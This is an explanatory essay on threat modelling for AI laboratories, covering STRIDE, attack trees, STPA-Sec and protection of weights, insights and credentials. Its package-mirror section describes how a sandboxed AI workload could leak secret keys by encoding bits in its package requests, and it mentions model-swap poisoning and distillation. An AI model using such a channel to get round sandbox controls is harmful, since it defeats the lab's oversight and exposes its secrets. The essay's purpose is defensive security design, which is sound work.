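# Threat Modelling from First Principles for AI Research Infrastructure

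## What is a threat model, and what is there to secure in an AI lab?

A threat model is a reasoned account of what an organisation protects, from whom, how it could be attacked, and what the defence assumes. Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that the company's employees did much of the early work on the method between roughly 1999 and 2012. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one variety as a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence for selected data within a system. That variety suits an AI laboratory because much of what a laboratory has to lose is data, including its model weights. These are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights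 and suitable hardware can run the model.

### The vocabulary, in one house

Shostack (2017) points out in *Threat Modeling* that anyone can threat-model a house, because everyone already knows that houses have doors, locks and windows. Suppose a widow keeps her will in a desk drawer at home. The will is the asset, something whose theft, alteration or loss would do serious harm. Her nephew, who suspects it leaves him nothing, is the adversary.

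W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body, distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is something harmful that could happen, such as a nephew reading a relative's private will. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible, such as a spare key under a flowerpot. An attack is the act of exploiting that weakness, as when the nephew uses the key to get in and read the will.

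An attack vector is a technique an attacker can use to make progress, such as taking the key from under the flowerpot or talking the cleaner into opening the door. A real operation usually chains several vectors, just as the nephew must get in, find the drawer and leave unnoticed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts a technique as a success only if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights. By that standard, breaking into the widow's garden shed would not count unless she keeps a house key there, and neither would running code on a company device with no useful permissions.

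Shostack puts the trust boundary around whatever you directly control, which for the widow means her outer walls and front door. Aarhus University's *The development process* gives the example of a line between elements that different people control. Neither quite covers the cleaner, whom the widow lets into the house but who should not read the will. The lock on the drawer is a second boundary, entirely inside property the widow controls. It is therefore more useful to define a trust boundary broadly, as a line across which data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. An AI lab needs the broader definition because it runs code it does not trust on machines it owns.

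A security measure is any technical, physical or organisational defence. The drawer lock is one, and so is a rule that the cleaner comes only when the widow is at home.

The last part is the assumptions. The widow assumes that the neighbour who holds another key will not lend it out. Shostack advises teams to write down every sentence that begins "I assume" and check afterwards whether it was right. In a laboratory, one might be "I assume the test machines cannot reach the internet", which remains an assumption until someone tests it.

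### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The nephew can harm the will by reading it, swapping a page, or hiding the whole document so that the executors never find it. These acts violate confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively, the three security aims that US law sets for federal information. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as disruption of access or use. Burning the will is therefore a loss of integrity, though it also leaves the executors with nothing to read.

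The aims can conflict. If the widow makes four photocopies, the nephew can no longer make the will's contents disappear by destroying one document, but he now has five documents he could find and read. Laboratories face the same trade-off when they back up or duplicate weights, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its attack vectors. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not integrity or availability, so a laboratory that used it as a complete threat model would omit sabotage.

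Under the NIST standard, an agency rates the harm from failing at each aim as low, moderate or high for every kind of information it holds. A system that holds several kinds takes the highest rating under each aim. In one worked example, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings, which need no secrecy but have a high need for integrity and availability, and routine office records, which rate low on all three aims. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing how the system works could do damage.

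Under this rule, a cluster that stores frontier weights takes the weights' rating, so even a trivial experiment on it is subject to the same security requirements. A laboratory that wants looser requirements for small experiments has to run them on a different system.

### Four questions and what a team produces

The most widely taught procedure consists of four questions that Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014.

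| Question | What the team produces | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | A diagram of the system and the data that flows through it | A floor plan showing the doors, the desk and everyone who holds a key |
| What can go wrong? | A list of threats | The nephew uses the flowerpot key; the cleaner reads the will |
| What are we going to do about it? | A decision on each threat | Take the key indoors; lock the drawer |
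| Did we do a good job? | A review | A friend tries to get in |

Teams usually answer the first question by drawing a data-flow diagram. A common notation has five symbols: a rectangle for a person or system outside the team's control, a rounded rectangle for a running process, a drum for stored data, an arrow for a data flow, and a dashed box for a trust boundary. W3C recommends giving every component a short identifier and describing each one in a dictionary. The diagram helps with the second question because the team can look at each arrow that crosses a trust boundary and ask what might come across it. Catalogues such as STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, can help the team find answers.

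The third question has four kinds of answer. The widow can mitigate a threat (lock the drawer), eliminate it (remove the flowerpot key), transfer it (leave the will with a solicitor) or accept it (live with the chance that somebody breaks a window). Shostack's fourth question was at first a nearly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found threats and had fixed them. He later widened it to ask whether the work was effective and worth the time. W3C treats the threat model as a living document, to be revised whenever the system gains or changes a function.

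Shostack asks "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?" because the second question would invite a team to analyse everything that already exists. The first keeps the team to the parts it is changing, where a finding has some chance of leading to a fix. He concedes that teams which each examine their own part can miss threats that arise only from the combination, but argues that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings anyone can act on. That trade-off is probably right for a mobile app. It is riskier for an AI lab, where an attack can pass through systems belonging to half a dozen teams while each team's own threat model looks sound. A lab therefore needs a coarse threat model of the whole system as well as the detailed ones.

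### The path of a model through a laboratory

Research infrastructure means the clusters, storage, code, tools, networks and accounts that a lab uses to develop and test models. The simplest way to map it is to follow a model from start to finish.

A model starts as data. RAND notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so the laboratory has less exclusive control over it than over most of the assets that follow. This is the first trust boundary, because strangers wrote the material and the laboratory's programs have to open, unpack and filter it.

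Researchers write the training code and keep it in repositories, shared stores that record every change. An automated service called a build pipeline tests that code and turns it into the software the cluster runs. Anyone who can change what the pipeline builds can change what happens on the cluster, and the pipeline also has access to its own passwords and keys. The boundary to mark is between one person's proposed change and the shared code that everyone's jobs depend on.

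Almost all of this software relies on public libraries. A package mirror keeps internal copies of these libraries so that machines without internet access can install them. The mirror has to fetch the copies from the internet, so it sits on the boundary between the laboratory and the outside world. It also serves many jobs at once, so a flaw in it exposes all of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services, but does not name them.

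The training cluster is a large set of processors that work as one machine, and it handles both data and code. In the first phase of training, it mostly does arithmetic. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Many of these tasks involve writing and running programs, so the cluster executes code that no person has read. This creates a boundary inside the cluster between the training job and the code the model has just written.

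Weight storage holds the lab's product, the model weights. These are files, and in 2024 RAND put their size at terabytes for a frontier model. If the aim is to prevent theft, the boundary around this storage is the most important one on the map.

Copies of the weights leave storage again for testing. Testers want to know what the model can do as an agent, acting over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code or for a model with tools. The laboratory has to guard the sandbox's boundaries with the internet and with its own other networks. OpenAI says it designed its newer network measures so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or those other networks.

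The laboratory's own staff also use its models, including as coding agents that edit the repositories used to build the next model. OpenAI treated internal deployments of frontier models, together with frontier reinforcement-learning runs, as its highest-risk workloads, because both can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A diagram can easily omit the boundary between the employee who gives an instruction and the agent that carries it out with some of that employee's access.

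Laptops and vendors are involved at nearly every point on the path. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers' code is stored on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, and that researchers, executives and many other staff carry critical knowledge in their heads. A laptop with no model weights on it can therefore still contain the method for producing better ones. RAND counts the services and equipment that an organisation uses, and the suppliers who have access to its information, as attack routes in their own right. A lab can depend very heavily on a vendor. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), for example, describes research clusters built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

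### Why an ordinary company network is easier

Security staff in an accounts department can block unfamiliar programs because the department runs much the same ones every month. An AI lab can't rely on this approach because its researchers routinely run new programs. In 2024, OpenAI attributed this difficulty to the "diverse and rapidly evolving nature of workloads", and its experience two years later gives an idea of how disruptive it can be. After a security incident that involved its own models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited path for code execution fairly quickly, but then had to review workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August 2026, a significant number of those involving its new model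 Astra were still waiting. Because a lab's workloads change so often, a diagram of its systems and the assumptions recorded with it go out of date quickly.

Researchers also need wide access to be productive, which conflicts with the usual advice to give each person as little access as possible. RAND argues that most uses of a model do not require reading the full weights, so most people could use an interface that runs the model without letting anyone copy it. The model's design is harder to restrict, because many researchers and engineers have to know it and it is small enough to memorize.

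AI labs also deliberately generate unknown programs and run them all day, whereas most companies treat the arrival of an unknown program as a security incident. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for workloads that execute model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that could be compromised merely by processing a model's output. This second category is broad, because it includes even programs that only read and score a model's answers.

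Finally, a few files hold much of the value. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Both figures are old, but the gap between them matters because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Concentration also helps the defender, because terabytes are slow to move and comparatively easy to notice in transit, and a laboratory can put its best defences around a handful of places.

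None of these conditions is unique to AI. Banks concentrate value, universities give researchers broad access, and cloud providers run strangers' code. But a cloud provider can keep its customers' programs well away from its own most valuable secrets. A lab testing an agent can't separate the agent's code from the weights as fully, because the machine that runs the model must hold a working copy of the weights and stay in constant contact with the sandbox where that code runs.

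## What does it mean to build a threat model from first principles?

A team can answer Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" by working through a list of threats that other people have already met. Alternatively, it can work out the answer from the asset itself and from what any attacker would have to do to harm it. This is first-principles reasoning, and it has five steps:

1. Name the loss that must not happen.
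2. List the physical and logical conditions that every attack causing this loss must meet.
3. Find where the defender can deny each condition.
4. Write down every assumption.
5. Turn the assumptions into security invariants, which are statements about the system that must always hold.

This way of reasoning is not a published standard for AI laboratories. The closest official document is NIST's guide to data-centric threat modelling, which Souppaya and Scarfone offer to organisations that would otherwise rely solely on conventional "best practice" recommendations. NIST issued the guide as a draft in March 2016 and, as of January 2025, still planned to finalise it. The five steps also draw on older work in computer security and on a method for preventing industrial accidents.

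### Start with the loss

Young and Leveson argue in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) that security staff and safety engineers share the basic task of preventing losses. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends a technique for preventing accidents in aircraft and power plants to cover deliberate attacks. The analyst first lists the losses the organisation cannot accept, then the system states that could lead to them, which safety engineers call hazards. In a nuclear plant, a release of radioactivity is an unacceptable loss whether a saboteur or a tired operator caused it. The analyst considers intent only near the end, when working out how the plant could get into a hazardous state.

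Starting with losses keeps the initial list short. A laboratory faces many possible attackers and attack vectors, but probably only a handful of losses it could not tolerate.

The wording of the loss affects which threats you notice. If the widow writes "my nephew takes the will", she will think about locks and forget that he could photograph it. "My nephew learns what the will says" covers the photograph, the copy at her solicitor's office and the cleaner's gossip.

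### Find what every attack must do

For the nephew to learn what the will says, a readable copy must exist or someone must remember the text. He or a helper must reach that copy or person, and the contents must get back to him. These conditions hold whether he climbs through a window or bribes a clerk. Getting into the house is not necessary, because the solicitor may have a copy. Leaving unnoticed is not necessary either, because he knows the contents even if the widow catches him on the stairs.

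Attack trees are a convenient way to draw such reasoning. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. The branches of an OR node are alternatives. For example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. The branches of an AND node are all required. To overhear the combination, the burglar must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers. If each step has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

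In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, because the burglar could hire thugs to make threats instead.

Alternatives therefore favour the attacker, who can always fall back on the next cheapest. Joint requirements favour the defender, who has to block only one of them. A first-principles analyst looks for joint requirements as close to the root as possible. Suppose that every attack causing the loss needs conditions A, B and C:

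loss ⇒ A and B and C

If the defender makes B false, no attack can cause the loss, and that includes attacks that nobody has thought of.

This helps with a difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder identified in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, which they call "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, the designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Reasoning from necessary conditions avoids the need for a complete list of attacks, but it relies on the analyst being right that the conditions are necessary. A mistaken condition can undermine every defence that rests on it, whereas a missing entry in a catalogue leaves one threat uncovered.

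### Deny the conditions

The eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also help identify places to deny a condition. The table below pairs them with illustrative examples from a laboratory.

| Principle | Rule | Example in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to inspect | A filter that only compares names with a fixed list |
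| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | New test machines start with no network routes |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Weight storage checks each read, not just the first |
| Open design | Depend on secret keys, not on a secret design | The defence survives a leak of the network diagram |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | Two people must approve a new copy of the weights |
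| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the job needs | A scoring program can read answers but cannot open connections |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise what all users share and depend on | Tests and training runs use separate package mirrors |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy and routine | Getting a package through the mirror is quicker than going around it |

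Saltzer and Schroeder say that these principles come from experience, so they are not axioms. They recommend the principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and they treat a violation as a warning that part of the design needs careful review. The list itself is open to argument. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* reports that a list of basic principles drawn up for a textbook did not match theirs.

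Saltzer and Schroeder also explained their subject from the bottom up, using examples of real systems, because they thought this was safer in a field full of ad hoc strategies. Building a threat model from first principles therefore involves some deduction, but the premises are judgements about how real machines and people behave, unlike the axioms of geometry.

### Turn assumptions into invariants

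A password of four letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who types one guess at a terminal every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a large computer might try a million a second, which would cut the time to less than half a second. How long the password holds out therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's speed, and if nobody writes that assumption down, nobody will notice when it stops being true.

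Assumptions also fail when engineers connect systems. Shostack explains that most threats that arise only from a combination come from violating an assumption on which one of the parts depends, as when a program that its designers never meant for the internet ends up on it. *SAFE and Secure*, which presents a combined method for analysing safety and security hazards, explicitly documents system assumptions that other analyses leave implicit.

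The team then has to separate the assumptions it can enforce from those it can't. For example, it can turn the assumption "the test machines cannot reach the internet" into the invariant "no test workload can reach the internet", then set up an automatic check that attempts a connection every hour and raises an alarm if one succeeds. STPA-Sec includes a similar step that maps losses to hazards and hazards to constraints, as described in a presentation at the INCOSE systems-engineering symposium (2021).

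An invariant must also hold when the system changes. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a particular file. The analyst must check O'Hara's current permissions, but also whether he can change them, whether he can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. Similarly, a test workload that can edit the firewall's rules can reach the internet, even if the rules block it today.

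Other assumptions concern people and organisations outside the laboratory's control. Schneier gives the example of PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose security might depend on nobody successfully bribing its programmers. A user of PGP can't turn that assumption into an invariant, so they can either rely on it less or accept the risk and say so.

### Catalogues and baselines

STRIDE, the best-known catalogue of threats, began as an internal memo at Microsoft. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that all the company's product teams use it to identify threats while designing a product. The six letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (Microsoft, 2007). Each is a failure of a property the system should have, such as integrity in the case of tampering.

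MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues that are much more detailed than STRIDE, which lists six broad kinds of harm. Each entry in ATT&CK describes a particular technique that attackers have used against computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues security measures rather than threats. The SL5 standard, named after the top level of RAND's scale of defences for AI laboratories, draws on it. An agency using SP 800-53 starts with a baseline, which is a minimum set of measures for a system rated low, moderate or high impact, and then adjusts it. An organisation that starts this way answers "What are we going to do about it?" before asking what can go wrong. This helps with common problems such as weak passwords, but it is a poor way to discover unusual ones.

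### One package mirror, two analyses

A package mirror is a good test of the two approaches because it looks like routine infrastructure but sits between untrusted code and the internet. One at OpenAI failed in July 2026. This example uses a simplified mirror that serves software packages to AI agents in test sandboxes. When an agent requests a package that the mirror does not hold, the mirror fetches it from a public registry.

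STRIDE starts from a diagram. Microsoft explains that once a team has drawn the elements, the list of potential threats follows automatically. Under the usual rule, a running process gets all six letters, stored data and data flows get T, I and D, and anything outside the team's control gets S and R. The mirror has one process, one store and three flows (to the sandboxes, to the registry and to its own store), with the sandboxes and the registry as outside parties. That makes 6 + 3 + 9 + 4 = 22 potential threats to consider for one small service. The table gives an example for each letter.

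| STRIDE category | What it means | A threat to the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | An attacker's server poses as the public registry |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone replaces a stored package with a malicious version |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Nobody can prove which workload requested a package |
| Information disclosure | Revealing information to someone who should not have it | An eavesdropper learns which packages the laboratory uses |
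| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | The mirror crashes and tests stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A workload exploits a flaw and takes over the mirror |

A takeover of the mirror is an especially important threat, because the mirror has internet access and the sandbox does not. A team might respond by patching the mirror quickly, limiting its permissions and encrypting its connection to the registry.

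The first-principles analysis starts from a loss in which information held by a test workload reaches someone outside the laboratory without permission. For this to happen, the workload must be able to affect something that crosses the laboratory's boundary, and someone outside must be able to observe the effect. Both conditions can be met while every component works as intended. For example, a workload chooses which packages to request, and the mirror passes on requests for packages it does not hold, so the workload's choice of packages can carry a message outside the laboratory.

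If a workload can choose from about a million (2²⁰) package names, each request can convey at most 20 bits through this channel, so seven requests are enough to leak a 128-bit secret key. A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take 400 billion requests, or nearly 13 years at a thousand requests a second. The channel is therefore a serious threat to keys and other short secrets, but it is far too slow for stealing the weights.

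An analyst using STRIDE could have classified this as information disclosure. But that category tends to make people think of eavesdroppers, and encryption, the usual defense against them, doesn't help when the sender wants the recipient to have the message.

The laboratory cannot deny workloads the ability to make requests, since that is what the mirror is for. It can stop their requests from causing traffic outside. One machine fetches an approved list of packages on a fixed schedule, while another, with no route to the internet, serves them to the sandboxes. Files travel only from the fetching machine to the serving machine. Three invariants follow:

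- The machine that serves test workloads has no route to the internet.
- No request from a test workload changes what the fetching machine asks for.
- No workload can alter a package that another workload will install.

The redesign also changes what the laboratory has to assume. With the original mirror, it had to assume that the software had no flaw a workload could exploit, which is practically impossible to verify. After the split, a workload that takes over the serving machine still can't reach the internet from it. The laboratory now depends on that machine having no route to the internet, which it can test. It also depends on whoever approves the list of packages. If researchers approve whatever their agents request, the agents can again influence what leaves the building, though more slowly.

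STPA-Sec would reveal problems that neither analysis has found so far. It examines each decision that controls the system for four kinds of error: making the decision when it is harmful, failing to make it when it is needed, making it at the wrong time, and letting it stand for too long or too short a time. Applied to package approval, it reveals drawbacks of the redesign. Even when no component has failed, a slow approval process can leave every sandbox running a library with a known flaw, and an old approval can remain in force after someone discovers that a package is malicious.

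The derivation nevertheless missed half of what STRIDE found. It did not identify crashes, missing records or a false registry, because the loss it started from required none of them. To find them, the team would have to name further losses, such as "unapproved code runs in training" or "tests stop for a week", and work through each one separately. The narrow focus helps set priorities because it shows that encrypting the connection to the registry does not help prevent a workload from sending information out, but it is dangerous if the team forgets that it chose to start from one loss.

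### When to use a list

Catalogues contain experience that no team would derive by itself. For example, attackers have published malicious packages under names very similar to those of popular packages, counting on programmers to mistype. Someone reasoning about necessary conditions would conclude that a bad package has to get into the mirror, but could easily miss that a typing error is enough to bring it in.

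Lists also help people who are not security experts. Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats, found that this worked "a lot better with some structure", and designed its threat-modelling tool with non-experts in mind. In Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the 1999 memo revolutionary and contrasts it with a paper on smart cards that he and Schneier wrote in the same period, which he describes as experts sharing their conclusions. A laboratory with hundreds of services can't put an expert on each one. Deriving threats is slower than using a list, and the result depends more on who does it. Schneier recommends asking other people to add to an attack tree, possibly over several months, and concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

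A catalogue's main weakness is that it can only list threats someone has already described. A method that examines components one at a time can also miss the effects of their interactions, a criticism that *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* makes of most traditional approaches. But the paper modifies STPA-Sec to follow data flows, which suggests that a method from accident prevention needs some adaptation for systems that mainly handle data, where copying a file can be disastrous without disturbing any physical process.

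A different objection concerns AI systems. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE and similar methods assume deterministic software, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same input and has trouble separating instructions from data. It concludes that developers can offer only statistical assurances about such systems. This is a strong argument against any defence that depends on a model refusing a bad instruction, but a much weaker one against an invariant about the network, because a machine with no route to the internet cannot reach it whatever text the model produces. The unpredictability of models is therefore a reason to put the important defences for research infrastructure outside them.

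In practice, people mix the methods. Shostack's textbook chapter, also called *Attack Trees*, suggests using trees to find threats, to organise threats found with other methods such as STRIDE, or both. The Infosecurity Magazine article warns that "taxonomy alone is insufficient" and assigns a different framework to each of Shostack's four questions. It uses MAESTRO, which divides an AI system into layers, to describe the system, and ATLAS to find what could go wrong. It then uses AIDEFEND, a collection of defences, to find responses, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to guide the review.

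A laboratory will probably get more from deriving its threat model first and consulting the catalogues afterwards. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, lists the conditions necessary for each, and then searches ATT&CK and ATLAS for a technique that would cause one of the losses without meeting its conditions. A single such technique shows that the derivation is wrong. This check uses the experience recorded in the catalogues without requiring them to be complete.

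### Who does this work

In the Help Net Security interview *AI isn't one system, and your threat model shouldn't be either*, Naor Penso, head of security at the AI hardware maker Cerebras Systems, recommends dividing AI systems by what they do, how people use them, how sensitive their data is and how much harm a failure could cause. An internal writing assistant then gets less attention than a model that represents core intellectual property. He would also monitor how models call external tools, since a change in the frequency or order of calls can indicate misuse. For example, a sudden run of requests to the package mirror for obscure packages would be worth investigating.

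OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes someone who models the misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cyber attacks, as well as loss of control and self-improvement. The person would also check that the company's tests of its models cover the severe risks, and explain to colleagues why expensive safeguards are worthwhile. The listed duties do not mention clusters, networks or weight storage. When OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time in 2026, however, it was in substance doing threat modelling for its infrastructure.

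The two kinds of work depend on each other. Whoever designs the package mirror has to assume something about how well the agents in the sandbox can find flaws in it, and the Preparedness team's job includes predicting such capabilities. If the team's forecast changes, the mirror's threat model has to change too.

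## Which assets matter, and what makes each hard to protect?

A laboratory has to know what it could lose before it can decide which losses it will not accept. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending laboratories against the most capable states, lists four kinds of critical asset: frontier models, research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable ones, inputs that someone could poison, and outputs that a rival could learn from. Credentials also belong on the list, because an attacker who has the right ones does not need to break in. So does computing capacity, because a lab without processors can do little with its other assets.

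### Model weights

Weights are the easiest asset to locate because they are a few very large files and only the systems that train, fine-tune, run or study the model need to read them. But copies accumulate, since each group of machines that runs the model holds one, and a training run saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let it restart after a fault. A checkpoint from near the end of training is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and it is easier to forget about.

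A thief with enough hardware to run the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The thief would probably gain little from selling access to the public, since the developer has more processors and lower costs. Theft is most useful when the developer has not released the model, or when the thief wants it for work that the developer would refuse to support.

A saboteur would rather change the weights than copy them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider crude tampering easy to detect because setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump above the values logged at earlier checkpoints. They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. As a defence, they recommend checksums, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents that change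 if even one number is altered. A matching checksum proves that the file is the one the lab approved, but not that the lab trained the model on clean data.

### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems substantially better, for instance more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Some apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Others make finished models cheaper or better to run. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public, unless a lab has built a proprietary implementation of the public idea.

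An insight may fill one sentence or tens of thousands of lines of code. Short insights are harder to protect because one person can memorise them. The difficulty also depends on how many staff need the insight, where they have written it down, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. A subtle training trick may not show in that behaviour, but anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through problems before answering.

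Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Even a valuable insight can be far less bulky than model weights. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
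| Form | A few very large files | Ideas, code, documents and settings |
| Size | Terabytes | From one sentence to a whole training pipeline |
| Where copies lie | Storage, checkpoints, machines that run the model | Laptops, repositories, chat logs, slides, draft papers, heads |
| Who needs them | Mostly machines | Researchers, engineers, some executives |
| What a thief gains | A working model at once | A way to improve every model trained later |
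| What the thief still needs | Hardware to run it | Hardware for training, data and skilled staff |
| When the value fades | When newer models overtake it | When others discover or publish the same idea |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the benefit of stolen insights a "generative advantage". An adversary who learned about RLHF before its inventors published it could have made every later model it trained more useful, even without obtaining a model. The potential gains are large. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. At that pace, a thief who obtained techniques worth a ninefold gain would save about two years.

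The value of an insight depends on who steals it. A technique that halves the computation needed for training is worth 50,000 extra processors to a company that already has 50,000, but only 50 to a group that has 50. The small group would do better to steal weights, or to sell the insight to a larger organization.

The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates how good ideas can get more out of hardware without removing the need for a large budget. Its models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovations with at least part of this efficiency. However, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its final training run excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

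### Compartmentalization

A lab can keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. It can't confine insights this way, because people have to discuss them, write them down and remember them. It can instead compartmentalize them, so that each laptop, document and person holds only a part. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalization.

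Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company in which one team has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses training data in another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. Because the company doesn't compartmentalise its information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. A thief could then steal the recipe by getting into any one of those employees' accounts or the laptop.

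Under a need-to-know rule, the recipe's team sends Dr Chen only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all her work requires. A stricter company gives the recipe's team the code name ALPINE and hers the code name SUMMIT. It logs every transfer between them, and the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT raises an alert. If each team also encrypts its files with its own keys, an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. In the most extreme version, the teams work in separate secure facilities and Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE.

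In terms of an attack tree, compartments replace an OR node with an AND node. Suppose that each of 200 researchers has a 1 per cent chance of giving away everything they know in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If all 200 know everything, the chance of losing the whole collection is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the lab divides the collection among four compartments of 50 people each, any one compartment has a 39 per cent chance of leaking, and the chance of losing all four is:

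(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)⁴ ≈ 2.4%

The chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 87 per cent. Compartments therefore don't make leaks rarer, but they greatly reduce how much the lab is likely to lose.

The calculation fails if any person or tool has access to all four compartments. A research director or system administrator might, as might an AI coding assistant that can search the entire codebase and suggest one team's methods to another. Compartments also can't divide an idea that fits in a sentence, so the only way to protect one is to tell fewer people. If ten researchers know it instead of 200, the chance of a leak falls from 87 to about 10 per cent. Both approaches hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and someone who has never heard of ALPINE's recipe can't improve it.

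### Data, code, keys and processors

Much of the data for the first phase of training is public, so a thief gains less from the raw text than from learning how the lab selected and cleaned it. Data for the later phases is smaller, mostly private and more revealing. It includes worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment combines a task, a place to attempt it and a program that scores the attempt. A rival who stole this data could use it to train their own model. A saboteur could do more harm than a thief, because altering the scoring program changes what the model learns to do.

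Code takes up little space, so copies end up on developers' machines and in notebooks, experimental branches and abandoned repositories. It contains many of the lab's insights in working form, so a thief wouldn't have to reconstruct them. A saboteur would be more interested in the build pipeline, since every job on the cluster depends on it.

Passwords, access tokens and keys are tiny and end up in places where nobody meant to store them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on the code-hosting site GitHub contain unprotected secrets. Most credentials are valuable only for what they unlock, but signing keys are an exception. A machine that accepts only approved models or programs recognises them by a digital signature, so whoever steals the signing key can pass off a poisoned model as genuine, even with a valid checksum. The lab can replace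 the key quickly, but it then has to recheck everything signed with the old key since the theft.

An intruder can use, interrupt or quietly waste computing capacity, but cannot copy it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives already protect availability well, because outages cost revenue and annoy customers. This is persuasive for the machines that serve customers, but less so for research clusters. A hidden fault that wastes a tenth of the time on 10,000 processors loses as much work as removing 1,000 of them, without causing an outage that would prompt an investigation. Banerjee and Aarne consider such sabotage quite plausible but leave it outside the scope of their study.

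### Model outputs and distillation

A lab that sells access to a model exposes a little of what it is trying to protect with every answer. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but rivals can do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a way to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and warns that the copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

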